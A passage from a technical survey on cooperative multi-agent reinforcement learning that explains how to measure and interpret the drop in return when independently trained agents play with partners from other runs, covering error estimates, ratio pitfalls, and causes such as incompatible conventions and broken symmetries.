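The usual calculation treats every off-diagonal entry of the JPC matrix as a separate observation. D runs give D(D − 1) of these entries. If s is their standard deviation, the standard error of their mean Ō is

s / √(D(D − 1)).

On small2, the smallest laser tag map, the 20 entries have a mean of 20.03 and a standard deviation of 9.32, so the standard error is 2.08.

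These 20 entries are not independent observations, because each run supplies a policy to eight of them. Five runs can form at most two pairs that share no run, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.

How much this matters depends on the game. Suppose the players' contributions add up, so that each entry is m + aᵢ + bⱼ, where aᵢ is the contribution of player 1 from run i and bⱼ is that of player 2 from run j. The 20 entries then contain only ten unknown contributions. If the two players' contributions are unrelated, the variance of Ō is a fifth of the variance of an entry, rather than the twentieth that the usual calculation assumes, so the true standard error is twice the usual figure. If a single network plays both roles, aᵢ and bᵢ are equal and the true standard error is 2.8 times the usual figure.

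The problem is milder in the matching game. When half of all runs settle on each letter, whether runs 0 and 1 match is independent of whether runs 0 and 2 match. The only repetition is that entries (i, j) and (j, i) are equal, so the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 1.4.

Forkel and colleagues point out that the mean is unbiased, so only the error bar is wrong. They still used the usual calculation for their main Hanabi scores, to match earlier papers and because more runs would have cost too much. The calculation remains in use, for example by Chirra and colleagues, who averaged all 30 ordered pairings of six runs. For the Yokai policies written by the language model GPT-6 Astra, they report means of 7.5 ± 0.5 with training partners and 7.3 ± 0.2 with strangers. Both means come from the same six policies, so if those policies differ mainly in general skill, the two means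 should be about equally uncertain. The smaller error then comes mostly from counting 30 pairings instead of six.

### Pairing each run once

The remedy that Forkel and colleagues propose in an appendix is to use each run in only one pairing. For two players, it works as follows:

1. Train 2m runs and divide them into m pairs.
2. Score each pair by averaging its two combinations of player 1 and player 2.
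3. Take the mean of the m scores, and their standard deviation σ̂ with m − 1 in the denominator.
4. The standard error is σ̂ / √m.

The m scores are independent because no two of them share a run. In a game with n players, each score uses n runs, so ten independent scores in five-player Hanabi would take 50 runs, at over 100 hours each.

Using separate pairs is unreliable with few runs. There are 15 ways to choose two separate pairs from the five runs on small2, and they give means between 15.4 and 28.6. If run 0 is paired with run 3 and run 1 with run 2, the scores are 15.50 and 15.35, which gives a mean of 15.4 with a standard error of 0.08, although the mean over all pairs is 20.03. Two scores can be close by luck, which is why a 95% confidence interval based on two scores should extend 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean. Forkel and colleagues used this method for their graphs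 of return against the entropy coefficient. They had 24 pairs per coefficient in Overcooked, from 48 runs, but only two in Hanabi, from four runs.

Pairing each run only once can also waste information. In the matching game with eight runs and evenly split conventions, the standard error is 2.5 points for the mean of four separate pairs and 0.9 points for the mean of all 28 pairs. If each score is the sum of the two players' contributions, the two means are equally precise. Researchers can therefore keep the mean over all pairs and find a better way to estimate its error.

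Wolski and colleagues adopted the one-pairing rule when they compared agents trained with the same and with different versions of the training code. They trained eight runs per version, and each run played one partner from each version, including its own. This gives 44 pairings within the 11 versions they analysed and 440 between versions. The 95% interval for the mean is 4.61 to 5.17 within versions and 4.75 to 4.94 between them. The between-version interval is about as wide as 440 independent pairings would produce, but each run appears in ten of those pairings, so the interval is probably too narrow.

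### Resampling whole runs

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. For a JPC matrix, the draws have to be whole runs, not single entries:

1. Draw D runs at random from the D available. A run may come up several times or not at all.
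2. Build the matrix for the drawn runs. Leave any pairing of a run with its own copy out of Ō.
3. Calculate D̄, Ō and the proportional loss.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the losses.

Step 2 excludes pairings between two copies of the same run because those agents trained together. With five runs, these would make up a fifth of the off-diagonal pairings on average, and including them would lower the loss on small2 from 0.34 to about 0.27.

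The jackknife, a simpler relative of the bootstrap, recomputes the loss with one run left out at a time. On small2 this gives losses of 0.353, 0.386, 0.335, 0.286 and 0.350. The standard error is the square root of (D − 1)/D times the sum of their squared deviations from their mean, or 0.065. A 95% interval for the loss of 0.342 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.52. Independent learners on this map clearly do worse with partners they didn't train with, but they could be losing anywhere from about a fifth to half of their reward.

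The jackknife standard error of Ō on this map is 2.0, almost the same as the usual figure of 2.08. The agreement is a coincidence. Player 1 from run 3 did unusually well with strangers and player 2 from run 3 did unusually badly, so their effects on the mean largely cancel out.

Neither method can add a behaviour that no run has learned. A bootstrap sample from five runs contains only 3.4 distinct runs on average, so bootstrap intervals are rough.

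### More episodes cannot replace more runs

Each entry in the matrix is an average over episodes, which adds a separate source of error. If single episodes have variance v and each pairing plays T of them, episode noise adds v / (T · D(D − 1)) to the variance of Ō. Playing more episodes shrinks this term towards zero but doesn't affect the variation between runs.

Lanctot and colleagues played 100 episodes per entry and gave no error bars. If tags on small2 occur independently at a steady rate, an episode return that averages about 20 has a standard deviation of roughly 4.5. Over 2,000 episodes, this contributes a standard error of 0.1 to Ō, compared with about 2 from the choice of runs. Playing 5,000 episodes per entry would reduce the 0.1 to 0.01 but leave the error from the choice of runs unchanged. Forkel and colleagues treat episode noise as negligible because their program can play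 5,000 games of Hanabi in about a quarter of a second.

An error bar based only on episodes would be tiny and would show only the uncertainty in how well these particular agents play together. Papers also confuse the standard deviation, which describes the spread of the scores, with the standard error of their mean. For one training setting in Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues report a score of 5.58 ± 8.08 with strangers and call the second number a standard error. But twelve scores between 0 and 25 with a mean of 5.58 cannot have a standard error above 3.1. The 8.08 is probably the standard deviation, which would make the standard error 8.08/√12, or about 2.3.

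### Scores that cluster around a few values

Scores with strangers often fall into groups, because two agents either share a convention or don't. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose among three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1. Agents that learn to earn the maximum settle on one of the first two actions, so strangers score either 2 or −2. If agents split evenly between the two, the mean is 0, a score that no pair gets. The pattern is weaker in Small2, but no pair of strangers there scored within two points of the mean of 20.03.

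A small set of runs can miss a group altogether. If a fifth of runs learn a rarer convention, a set of five will miss it 33% of the time, and a set of eight 17% of the time. It takes 14 runs to get the chance below 5%. If every run in the matching game chooses A, all entries are equal, so the loss is 0 with a standard error of 0. The bootstrap and the one-pairing rule give the same false certainty. Wolski and colleagues saw several clusters in their Yokai scores and trained eight runs per version for that reason, at up to nine hours a run.

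Clustering also makes some common summaries unsuitable. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, because outliers have little effect on it. In a JPC matrix, the lowest quarter may be the pairs whose conventions clash. If 80% of runs choose A in the matching game, 32% of pairs of strangers fail to match and the expected loss is 0.32. The loss calculated from the interquartile mean would be only 0.14.

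### One failed run, and what happens when researchers discard it

Sometimes a run's agents fail to learn the game. With five runs, one failed run affects one of the five diagonal entries and eight of the 20 off-diagonal entries. If its agents earn nothing with any partner and every other pair earns g, then D̄ is 0.8g and Ō is 0.6g. The loss is 0.25 even though no two runs learned conflicting conventions. In general, f failed runs out of D produce a loss of f/(D − 1). Giving every policy equal weight in both means does not prevent this, because a failed agent lowers its partner's return as well as its own.

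In one version that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. They argue that playing every run against all the others would give those three a disproportionate number of pairings. However, each run appears in a quarter of the pairings whether it plays all the others (seven of 28) or only one (one of four). Pairing each run only once therefore doesn't reduce the average influence of weak runs, but it does make their influence depend on the draw, since the three can appear in either two or three of the four pairs.

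Wolski and colleagues discarded whole versions of the code if the mean score with training partners was below 5. This removed 11 of the 22 versions, and with them half of the 176 trained policies. The threshold is sensible because a Yokai team that uses every hint correctly but never stops early earns 4 points. Without the filter, much of the matrix would have shown agents that could not play the game, and their low scores would have revealed little about conventions.

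But the scores left after filtering measure only how well agents cooperate when training succeeds, not how often it fails. Half of the 22 versions failed the threshold. A threshold on the score with training partners can also remove agents that cooperate well with strangers. The policies that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Yokai in Chirra and colleagues' experiments averaged 4.9 with training partners and 4.7 with strangers. They would have narrowly failed this test, although few of the trained agents scored above 4.7 with strangers.

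Selecting agents by the loss itself is riskier. For three-player Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained PPO agents with several entropy coefficients and reported the lowest coefficient at which the scores with training partners and strangers matched. The selected agents scored 0.9 with both, a loss of 0, because they had learned to stop the game on the first move and rely on the cards already being sorted. Agents trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions, had a loss of 0.6 but scored 1.2 with strangers.

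Choosing the best of many settings after seeing the results causes a similar problem, because luck has usually raised the best score. Forkel and colleagues chose an entropy coefficient of 0.05 because agents trained with it scored well with partners they hadn't trained with. They then trained new runs with that coefficient and published the score from those runs, which avoids the problem.

### The ratio depends on where zero is

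If a game's designer adds a constant c to every return, D̄ and Ō both rise by c and the gap between them stays the same, but the loss becomes

((D̄ + c) − (Ō + c)) / (D̄ + c) = (D̄ − Ō) / (D̄ + c).

On small2, adding 10 points to every return would lower the loss from 0.34 to 0.26, and subtracting 20 would raise it to almost 1, even though the agents would behave the same way. The ratio depends on the zero point of the returns but not on their units, since multiplying every return by a positive constant has no effect.

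Lanctot and colleagues apply the same formula to games with negative rewards, which causes several problems:

- If strangers have a negative mean return, the loss is greater than 1 and no longer a share of anything. In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, means of 154 and −55 give 1.36.
- If D̄ is zero, the loss is undefined.
- If D̄ is negative, the sign is reversed. Means of −10 with training partners and −20 with strangers give a loss of −1, as if strangers did better.

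A small positive D̄ also makes the loss unreliable. For agents trained with Other-Play in four-player Yokai, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report a D̄ of 0.2 and an off-diagonal mean of 0.1. These figures give a loss of 0.5, but rounding alone means it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

The three-action game combines these problems with clustering. Training partners earn 2 and strangers earn 0 on average, so the expected loss is 1. A set of five runs gives a loss of 0, 0.8 or 1.2, depending on how the runs divide between the two conventions. Adding 2 points to every payoff changes these losses to 0, 0.4 and 0.6.

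### A lower loss but a worse score in Yokai

The zero point of the score is partly a matter of choice in Yokai too. Ruhdorfer and colleagues made lost games score below zero, deducting points for unsorted colours, wrong hints and stopping too early. They did this so that agents wouldn't give up on winning just to avoid the penalties for wrong hints. They trained 12 runs per method on the two-player game with nine cards, in which agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at. The last three columns are calculated from their means.

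| Method | With training partners | With strangers | Difference | Loss | Loss after subtracting 2 from every return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| High-entropy independent PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Off-belief learning trains agents in levels, and the agents at each level interpret past moves as if the policy from the level below had made them. Off-belief agents lose a smaller share of their return with strangers than high-entropy PPO agents do (0.38 against 0.45), but they also score less with strangers (2.8 against 4.1). Their loss is smaller because they score poorly even with their training partners. Of the two, high-entropy PPO is the better choice for playing with strangers, though the ratio might be more useful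 for studying how much agents depend on their training partners.

Even that ranking depends on the zero point. Subtracting a constant greater than 1.5, such as 2, from every return reverses it, as long as both means with training partners stay positive. The ranking by score with strangers doesn't change, but it is uncertain. The standard errors are 0.3 for off-belief learning and 0.8 for high-entropy PPO, so the difference of 1.3 is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

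When two methods do equally well with training partners, the ratio and the score with strangers always rank them the same way, as with the two PPO methods in the table.

Other papers may calculate their percentages with a different ratio. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report a "symmetric percentage difference" of 43.9%, which is the gap between two mean scores divided by their average. The two means are the best score with training partners, 7.5, and the best score with strangers, 4.8, and they come from different methods. Dividing the same gap by 7.5 gives 36%, and the loss for Other-Play alone is 27%.

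### What to report

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They ask researchers to state the number of training runs and the evaluation settings, among other details. For joint policy correlation, a useful report contains:

- both means, D̄ and Ō, with their difference and the proportional loss;
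- the full matrix, so that readers can see clusters and failed runs and resample the runs themselves;
- the number of runs, and separately the number of episodes per pairing;
- an error bar that treats runs as the unit, with the method used to calculate it;
- the rule for discarding runs or choosing settings, when the researchers fixed it, how many runs it removed, and the results without it.

If returns can be negative or their zero point is arbitrary, a report should give the difference in returns before the ratio. For small2, the summary would be that over five runs, with 100 episodes per pairing, agents averaged 30.4 with their training partners and 20.0 with partners from other runs. That is a difference of 10.4 and a proportional loss of 0.34, with a jackknife 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.52 for the loss.

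## Why agents from separate runs fail to fit together

On small2, the smallest laser tag map, agents lost about a third of their reward with partners from other runs, but that figure does not identify the cause. Gessler and colleagues list three causes: poor runs, policies that break down in unfamiliar situations, and incompatible conventions. A partner from another run can expose the second problem by leading an agent into situations it never met in training. Incompatible conventions include attaching different meanings to the same signal, which happens only when some player has information that another lacks.

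### Equally good conventions

Training rewards two agents for agreeing, whatever they agree on. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives a simple example in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. Agents trained together learn to match every time. Agents from separate runs have no shared way to tell the levers apart, so they match one time in ten and earn 0.1 on average.

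Now suppose that one of the levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. It is the only lever that differs from the rest, so two players who have never met can both single it out and earn 0.9, against an average of 0.11 if each picks one of the nine better levers at random. Ordinary training leads away from the 0.9 lever, because every other lever pays more once a training partner has settled on it. In the paper's experiment with this game, the researchers calculated each update exactly instead of estimating it from sampled episodes, so the runs could differ only in their random starting policies. Those differences alone led the runs to different levers.

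The expected loss for two players follows from how often strangers clash and how much a clash costs. Suppose each run settles on one of k equally likely conventions. A pair earns M if its conventions match and m if they do not. Training partners always match, so D̄ = M. Strangers match with probability 1/k, so on average

Ō = M/k + (1 − 1/k) · m.

The difference D̄ − Ō is (1 − 1/k)(M − m). Dividing by M gives

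R₋ = (1 − 1/k)(1 − m/M).

The first factor is the chance that two strangers clash, and the second is the share of the return that a clash costs. For ten equal levers, k = 10, M = 1 and m = 0, so the loss is 0.9. The same loss can come from very different games, and a small loss does not mean that there are few conventions. A hundred conventions that cost a tenth of the return when they clash give a loss of 0.099, while two that cost everything give 0.5. If some conventions are more likely than others, the sum of their squared probabilities replaces 1/k. (Larger teams also require a count of how many runs are represented.)

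In Forkel and colleagues' three-action game, k = 2, M = 2 and m = −2, so the formula gives the loss of 1 mentioned earlier. Agents from separate runs could have scored 1 instead of 0 by choosing the third action, which always yields 1.

That safe action is the best choice at the start of training. The first two actions are worth only 1/3 each against a partner who picks all three equally often. If the partner chooses the first action with probability p and the second with probability r, the first is worth 1 + p − 3r. The first action therefore becomes better than the safe one once the partner picks it more than three times as often as the second. The same holds with the two actions swapped, so which one gets ahead depends on chance. Forkel and colleagues' agents ended up choosing one of the two risky actions when the entropy coefficient was low.

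Separately trained agents do not always develop conflicting conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that five separately trained sets of driving agents drove about as successfully and realistically with agents from other sets as with their training partners. Lanes and road layouts may have led every run to the same conventions about who goes where, whereas the robots in the swerving example from Treutlein and colleagues have no such guide.

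### Broken symmetries

The nine better levers are interchangeable because swapping their labels doesn't change the game. This is a symmetry, a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. If a robot has to reach the middle of a square room, mirroring the room and swapping "left" with "right" gives the same task. Swapping the colours of the cards in Hanabi also leaves the game unchanged.

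A policy breaks a symmetry if the relabelling turns it into a different policy. Always pulling lever 3 breaks a symmetry, because swapping levers 3 and 4 turns it into always pulling lever 4, but always pulling the 0.9 lever breaks none. Relabelling both partners' policies in the same way leaves their return unchanged, so for every solution that breaks a symmetry there is at least one other equally good solution. If the learning algorithm also treats all labels alike, training is equally likely to produce each of these solutions, as the formula assumes.

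Some conventions clash even though no relabelling turns one into the other. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained one Hanabi agent that used rank hints to tell its partner to play a card. They trained another to use colour hints for this by adding a reward for colour hints early in training. The rank agent was one of five that they trained with Other-Play, and these five averaged 22.8 points with the rank agent and 4.1 with the colour agent. Colours and ranks are not interchangeable in Hanabi, so this mismatch does not come from a broken symmetry. The experiment also illustrates how a small change early in training can determine the final convention.

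### Signals with arbitrary meanings

Hidden information creates conventions in games that would otherwise need none. In a signalling game from *Off-Belief Learning*, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up some reward to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game. If she doesn't end it, Bob then either guesses or ends it himself. Both players receive the payoffs below, which are from Forkel and colleagues' version.

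| Alice | Bob | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light | Ends the game | 1 |
| Pays 3 to reveal the animal | Guesses correctly | 7 |
| Ends the game | No move | 1 |

(Revealing costs 5 in the original version, which leaves 5 points, and Bob gets only 0.5 for ending the game.)

The light has no meaning of its own. Suppose that early in training Alice happens to switch it on for 60% of cats and 40% of dogs. When Bob sees the light on, the animal is a cat with probability 0.6, so guessing "cat" earns him an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. This is more than the 1 point for ending the game, so Bob learns to guess "cat". Alice then earns 10 points by switching the light on for a cat, so she does it more often, and the code becomes fixed. If she had happened to switch it on more often for dogs in the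 first few episodes, "on" would have come to mean "dog".

Each code earns 10 with a training partner and −10 with a partner who uses the opposite code, so the expected loss is (1/2)(1 + 1) = 1. Revealing the animal earns 7, after a penalty, with any partner who guesses what it sees, so the loss is 0. But training partners who reveal the animal earn 3 points less than those who share a code, so ordinary training favours the code. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which gives the same kind of game to language models, notes that independent agents cannot agree on a code within a single round.

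Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs on the original game and matched every Alice with every Bob. About half of the entries in the resulting grid of scores were 10 and half were −10, in a checkerboard-like pattern.

A hint in Hanabi can carry information through the game's rules and through convention. If a player points out a green card, the card is certainly green. If the players also have a convention of hinting only cards that are ready to play, the hint means "play this" as well. A partner who doesn't know the convention can rely only on the first meaning. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from a separate run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

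With more signals, counting codes overstates the loss. Three animals and three signals allow six codes, and with k = 6 and no reward for a wrong guess, the formula gives 5/6. But two different codes can agree about one animal. Averaged over all pairs of codes, Bob reads a signal correctly one time in three, so the true loss is 2/3. The formula holds here only if m is the average return over all pairs of different codes, not the return for a complete misunderstanding.

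### Situations an agent never met in training

An agent can also fail with a partner it hasn't trained with even when the two don't need a shared convention. Gessler and colleagues show this with a variant of the signalling game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. The animal determines whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. Bob can therefore guess the animal correctly with any Alice by checking whether the number is odd or even.

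Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs with independent Q-learning. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with agents from other pairs, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob encountered every bulb in training and scored perfectly with every Alice. Such training can't fix a convention mismatch, since no single way of reading the light works for both codes in the cat and dog game.

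The same thing happens in the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything. When human partners left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. They had all the skills they needed to keep making soup, but had not learned to use them in a kitchen in that state.

To find out how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues changed where training episodes began. Ten times during training, they let all pairs of runs play together, saved every tenth state, and started new training episodes from randomly chosen saved states. Agents still trained only with their own partners. The table gives mean scores from ten runs, with gaps calculated from the means. The last four kitchens are from Overcooked V2, the partially observable version.

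| Kitchen | Usual training: partners / strangers | Gap | Added starting states: partners / strangers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 7 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 136 | 170 / 112 | 58 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 209 | 156 / −17 | 173 |
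| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 176 | 165 / −16 | 181 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 145 / −81 | 226 | 161 / −55 | 216 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap in the original game comes largely from unfamiliar situations. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappears. In Coordination Ring, the score with strangers doubled, but the score with training partners also rose, and most of the gap remained. Gessler and colleagues mention that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so conflicting conventions may explain some of the remaining gap. Besides widening the agents' experience, the method may have led them towards the same habits, because all ten runs drew on the same collection of states.

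The extra states helped much less in most of the Overcooked V2 kitchens, where the cook who could see the recipe often signalled it by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. Unfamiliar partners stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where a cook shows which recipe to make by putting an ingredient in the pot. The meaning of that action is much less arbitrary, so an unfamiliar partner that has seen enough of the kitchen has a better chance of interpreting it.

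### Runs of unequal skill

Some runs produce worse players. A weak player does badly even with its own training partner, whereas agents with conflicting conventions do well with theirs. Differences in skill cause a loss when a weak player reduces what its partner can achieve and the players in a run tend to be weak together.

Suppose the return is the product of the two players' skills, and both players have a skill of 1 in half of the runs and 0.5 in the other half. Training partners then have an average return of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Agents from separate runs average 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the loss is 0.1, even though no agents misunderstand each other. If the weak players had a skill of 0, the loss would be 0.5. Moderate differences in skill therefore explain only a small loss, but runs that fail completely can explain a large one.

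### Telling the causes apart

The JPC matrix gives the first clues to the cause, and further tests can narrow it down. Some of these tests come from published work, while others follow from the definitions but were not tried in the studies discussed here.

| Suspected cause | Clue in the matrix | Further test | Basis of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting conventions | High diagonal, with blocks of compatible runs | Group the runs by their returns | Published |
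| Broken symmetry | High diagonal, often with blocks | Relabel one agent's actions and observations, then replay | Reasoning |
| Conflicting signals | High diagonal, often with blocks | Compare how agents respond to each signal | Published |
| Unfamiliar situations | High diagonal, sometimes with unequal mirrored entries | Retrain from more varied starting states | Published |
| Unequal skill | Low diagonal entry, with a weak row and column | Recalculate without the weak run | Reasoning |

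Blocks become visible when compatible runs are next to each other. In the cat and dog game, sorting the runs by code turns the checkerboard into two blocks of 10 on the diagonal and two of −10 off it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, automate the sorting in two ways. The first treats each row as a list of features and puts runs with similar rows in the same group. The second approximates the return of runs i and j as

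Xᵢⱼ ≈ Σ Zᵢₛ · wₛ · Zⱼₛ, summing over the conventions s,

where Zᵢₛ is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly run i follows convention s, and wₛ is the return when both players follow it. Researchers have to choose the number of conventions in advance for both methods. An earlier version of *ConventionPlay* (2026) reports distinct clusters of compatible policies in a matrix of separately trained agents.

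The second method assumes that two agents with the same convention always work well together. Sriraman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when players must take different roles and nothing in the game assigns them. For example, if two cooks both insist on chopping, nobody serves the food. The method's formula also predicts a return of 0 for agents with no convention in common, so in the cat and dog game, researchers would have to add 10 to every return before using the formula.

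Blocks can appear even when conventions don't conflict. In the button game, for example, they can appear because a Bob that has learned to respond to only a few bulbs does well with any Alice that lights the same ones. When each player has its own network, mirrored entries, which swap the runs supplying the two players, offer another clue. If both players in a run follow the same convention, a clash between two runs should lower the return by about the same amount whichever run supplies player 1.

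Small2 does not fit that pattern. Its runs appear to form two compatible groups, runs 0 and 1 and runs 2 and 4. Agents from different runs average a return of 28.6 when paired within a group and 18.3 when paired across the two groups. But pairing runs 0 and 3 gave very different returns depending on which run supplied which player, so a simple clash of conventions cannot be the whole explanation. Player 2 from run 3 did well only with its training partner, so it may have been able to cope only with that partner's habits. With only five runs, the apparent groups may also be due to chance.

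A weak row or column is a sign of a failed run only if the diagonal entry is weak too. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* includes a Hanabi matrix for 12 agents with four network designs, all trained with Other-Play. Pairs of agents from different runs averaged 15.32 over 132 entries. Without the worst agent, the average over the remaining 110 entries was 18.28, so the 22 entries involving that agent must have averaged only about 0.5. Yet the 12 agents averaged 23.93 with their training partners, with a standard error of 0.02, so every one must have scored close to 24. The worst agent was a strong player with an unusual convention, and discarding it as a failed run would have hidden a real mismatch. It was probably the agent that the paper describes as using every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

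The paper found such conventions by tabulating how often each action followed each hint over 1,000 games between training partners. Comparing two agents' tables shows where one would misread the other. The tables cover only a single step, so they could miss a signal that depends on several earlier moves.

Researchers can test for a broken symmetry by translating one agent's observations and actions according to a relabelling and having it play the same stranger again. If Bob has the opposite code, swapping "cat" and "dog" for him raises the return from −10 to 10. If some relabelling raises the return to the level of training partners, the broken symmetry explains the earlier low return. Hanabi's five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the best of 120 noisy scores will look good partly by luck, so researchers should choose the relabelling on one set of games and measure the return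 on another.

A related test needs only one training run. Researchers pair an agent with relabelled copies of its training partner and average the returns over all relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. In the three-action game this average is (2 − 2)/2 = 0, the same as the expected return with partners from other runs. If the actual return with such partners is clearly lower than this average, broken symmetries cannot explain the entire loss.

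Researchers can also test whether unfamiliar situations are the problem without retraining the agents. They can save the state in which two agents from separate runs get stuck, then replace one agent with the other's training partner. If play resumes, the remaining agent can handle the situation, and the original pair's behaviour probably clashed. If the training partners also get stuck, the situation is more likely to be the problem. Agents with a memory would also need the record of earlier play, which may cause part of their difficulty.

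### When several solutions tie

Separately trained agents may still fail to fit together after broken symmetries are removed. In the setting that Treutlein and colleagues analyse, people who train agents separately can agree on a learning algorithm but not on labels for the actions. Other-Play seems suited to this setting because it trains an agent to do well with randomly relabelled copies of its partner. In the lever game, it leads every agent to choose the 0.9 lever. However, the earlier argument that Other-Play is the best possible choice assumed that only one solution achieves the highest score.

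Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they do not. After the first round, each sees what the other did. Because the levers have no labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If they failed to match, they choose at random again. If they matched, they can guarantee another match either by both repeating their choice or by both switching levers. Either policy earns 1 point in the second round in the half of games where the first round was a match, for an average of 0.5.

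When one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and average −0.5. If runs learn the two policies equally often, agents from separate runs earn 0 on average and the loss is (1/2)(1 + 0.5/0.5) = 1. Relabelling the levers cannot help, because "repeat" means the same thing whatever the levers are called, so neither policy breaks a symmetry. Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play learned both policies about equally well, and the matrix showed incompatible groups.

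Treutlein and colleagues propose a way to break the tie. Everyone agrees in advance on a function that assigns a number to each policy, then trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest number. Their function was a neural network with random weights from a fixed seed. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents in two small games came close to the best possible score with independently trained partners. But the researchers consider this unsatisfactory, because agreeing on an arbitrary function is much like agreeing on an arbitrary lever. A shared preference for simple policies would be less arbitrary, and might favour repeating over switching.

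They also suggest that ties, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the gap of more than 8 points that Other-Play left in Hanabi. One agent accounted for about 3 of those points. Hu and colleagues later trained five Other-Play agents with a different network. These agents scored 24.14 with training partners and 21.77 with strangers, a gap of 2.4. The choice of network may therefore affect which of several tied solutions training finds. Ties cause little loss if nearly every run finds the same solution.

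## What the loss shows in games with a shared reward

In a shared-reward game, no player can gain from another's mistake, so the whole team loses reward when agents do worse with partners they didn't train with. Ordinary training leads to large losses in Overcooked V2 and Yokai. Researchers have reduced these losses by relabelling the training partner's actions and observations, keeping the agents' choices more random during training, and having language models write the policies.

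### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed six kitchens for Overcooked V2 in which one cook knows the current recipe and another needs to know it. The kitchens come in three pairs, each with a simpler and a more complex version, and the pairs differ in how the recipe can get across:

- In Grounded Coordination, a cook can press a button that displays the recipe for a short time, at a cost of 5 points.
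- In Test-Time Protocol, there is no button, but the cooks find out when a delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a code by trial and error during the episode.
- In Demo Cook, there is no button and no feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can only start cooking it and leave the partner to draw the right conclusion.

In all six kitchens, the cooks can also invent signals that carry no penalty, such as leaving a particular ingredient on a counter. They earn 20 points for a correct dish and lose 20 for a wrong one. Gessler and colleagues trained ten runs with PPO in each kitchen and played 500 episodes per pairing. The losses are calculated from their means.

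| Kitchen | With training partners | With strangers | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 136 | 0.79 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 155 | 0.79 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 209 | 1.36 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 176 | 1.07 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 145 | −81 | 226 | 1.56 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 194 | −30 | 224 | 1.15 |

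In four of the six kitchens, strangers averaged below 0, the score of a team that stood still. In Test-Time Protocol Simple, training partners delivered about seven more correct dishes than wrong ones per episode, while strangers delivered about four more wrong dishes than correct ones. Scores also varied widely between pairs of strangers in Grounded Coordination Simple, with a standard deviation of 124 points, so some pairs probably understood each other while others kept serving the wrong dish.

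In nine-card Yokai, independent PPO scored 7.5 with training partners and 1.6 with strangers, which is also a loss of 0.79. With 16 cards, it scored 0.0 with both, because the agents never learned to play the game.

### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play reduces the loss by making arbitrary conventions useless during training. It needs a list of the game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* adds them to an ordinary learning algorithm as follows:

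1. At the start of each episode, draw a relabelling at random for each agent.
2. Translate everything the agent observes into its own labels.
3. Let the agent choose an action in those labels, and translate the action back before carrying it out.
4. Give all agents the usual reward and update their policies as usual.

In Hanabi, the relabellings swap the colours of the cards. If one player hints "blue", the partner may see a hint about green in one episode and about red in the next, so a code that gives each colour its own secret meaning stops working. Agents can still use a code in which every colour hint means the same thing. For example, one of the paper's Other-Play agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

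Ordinary training looks for the joint policy π = (π₁, π₂) with the highest J(π₁, π₂), the expected return when the two players play together. Other-Play maximises

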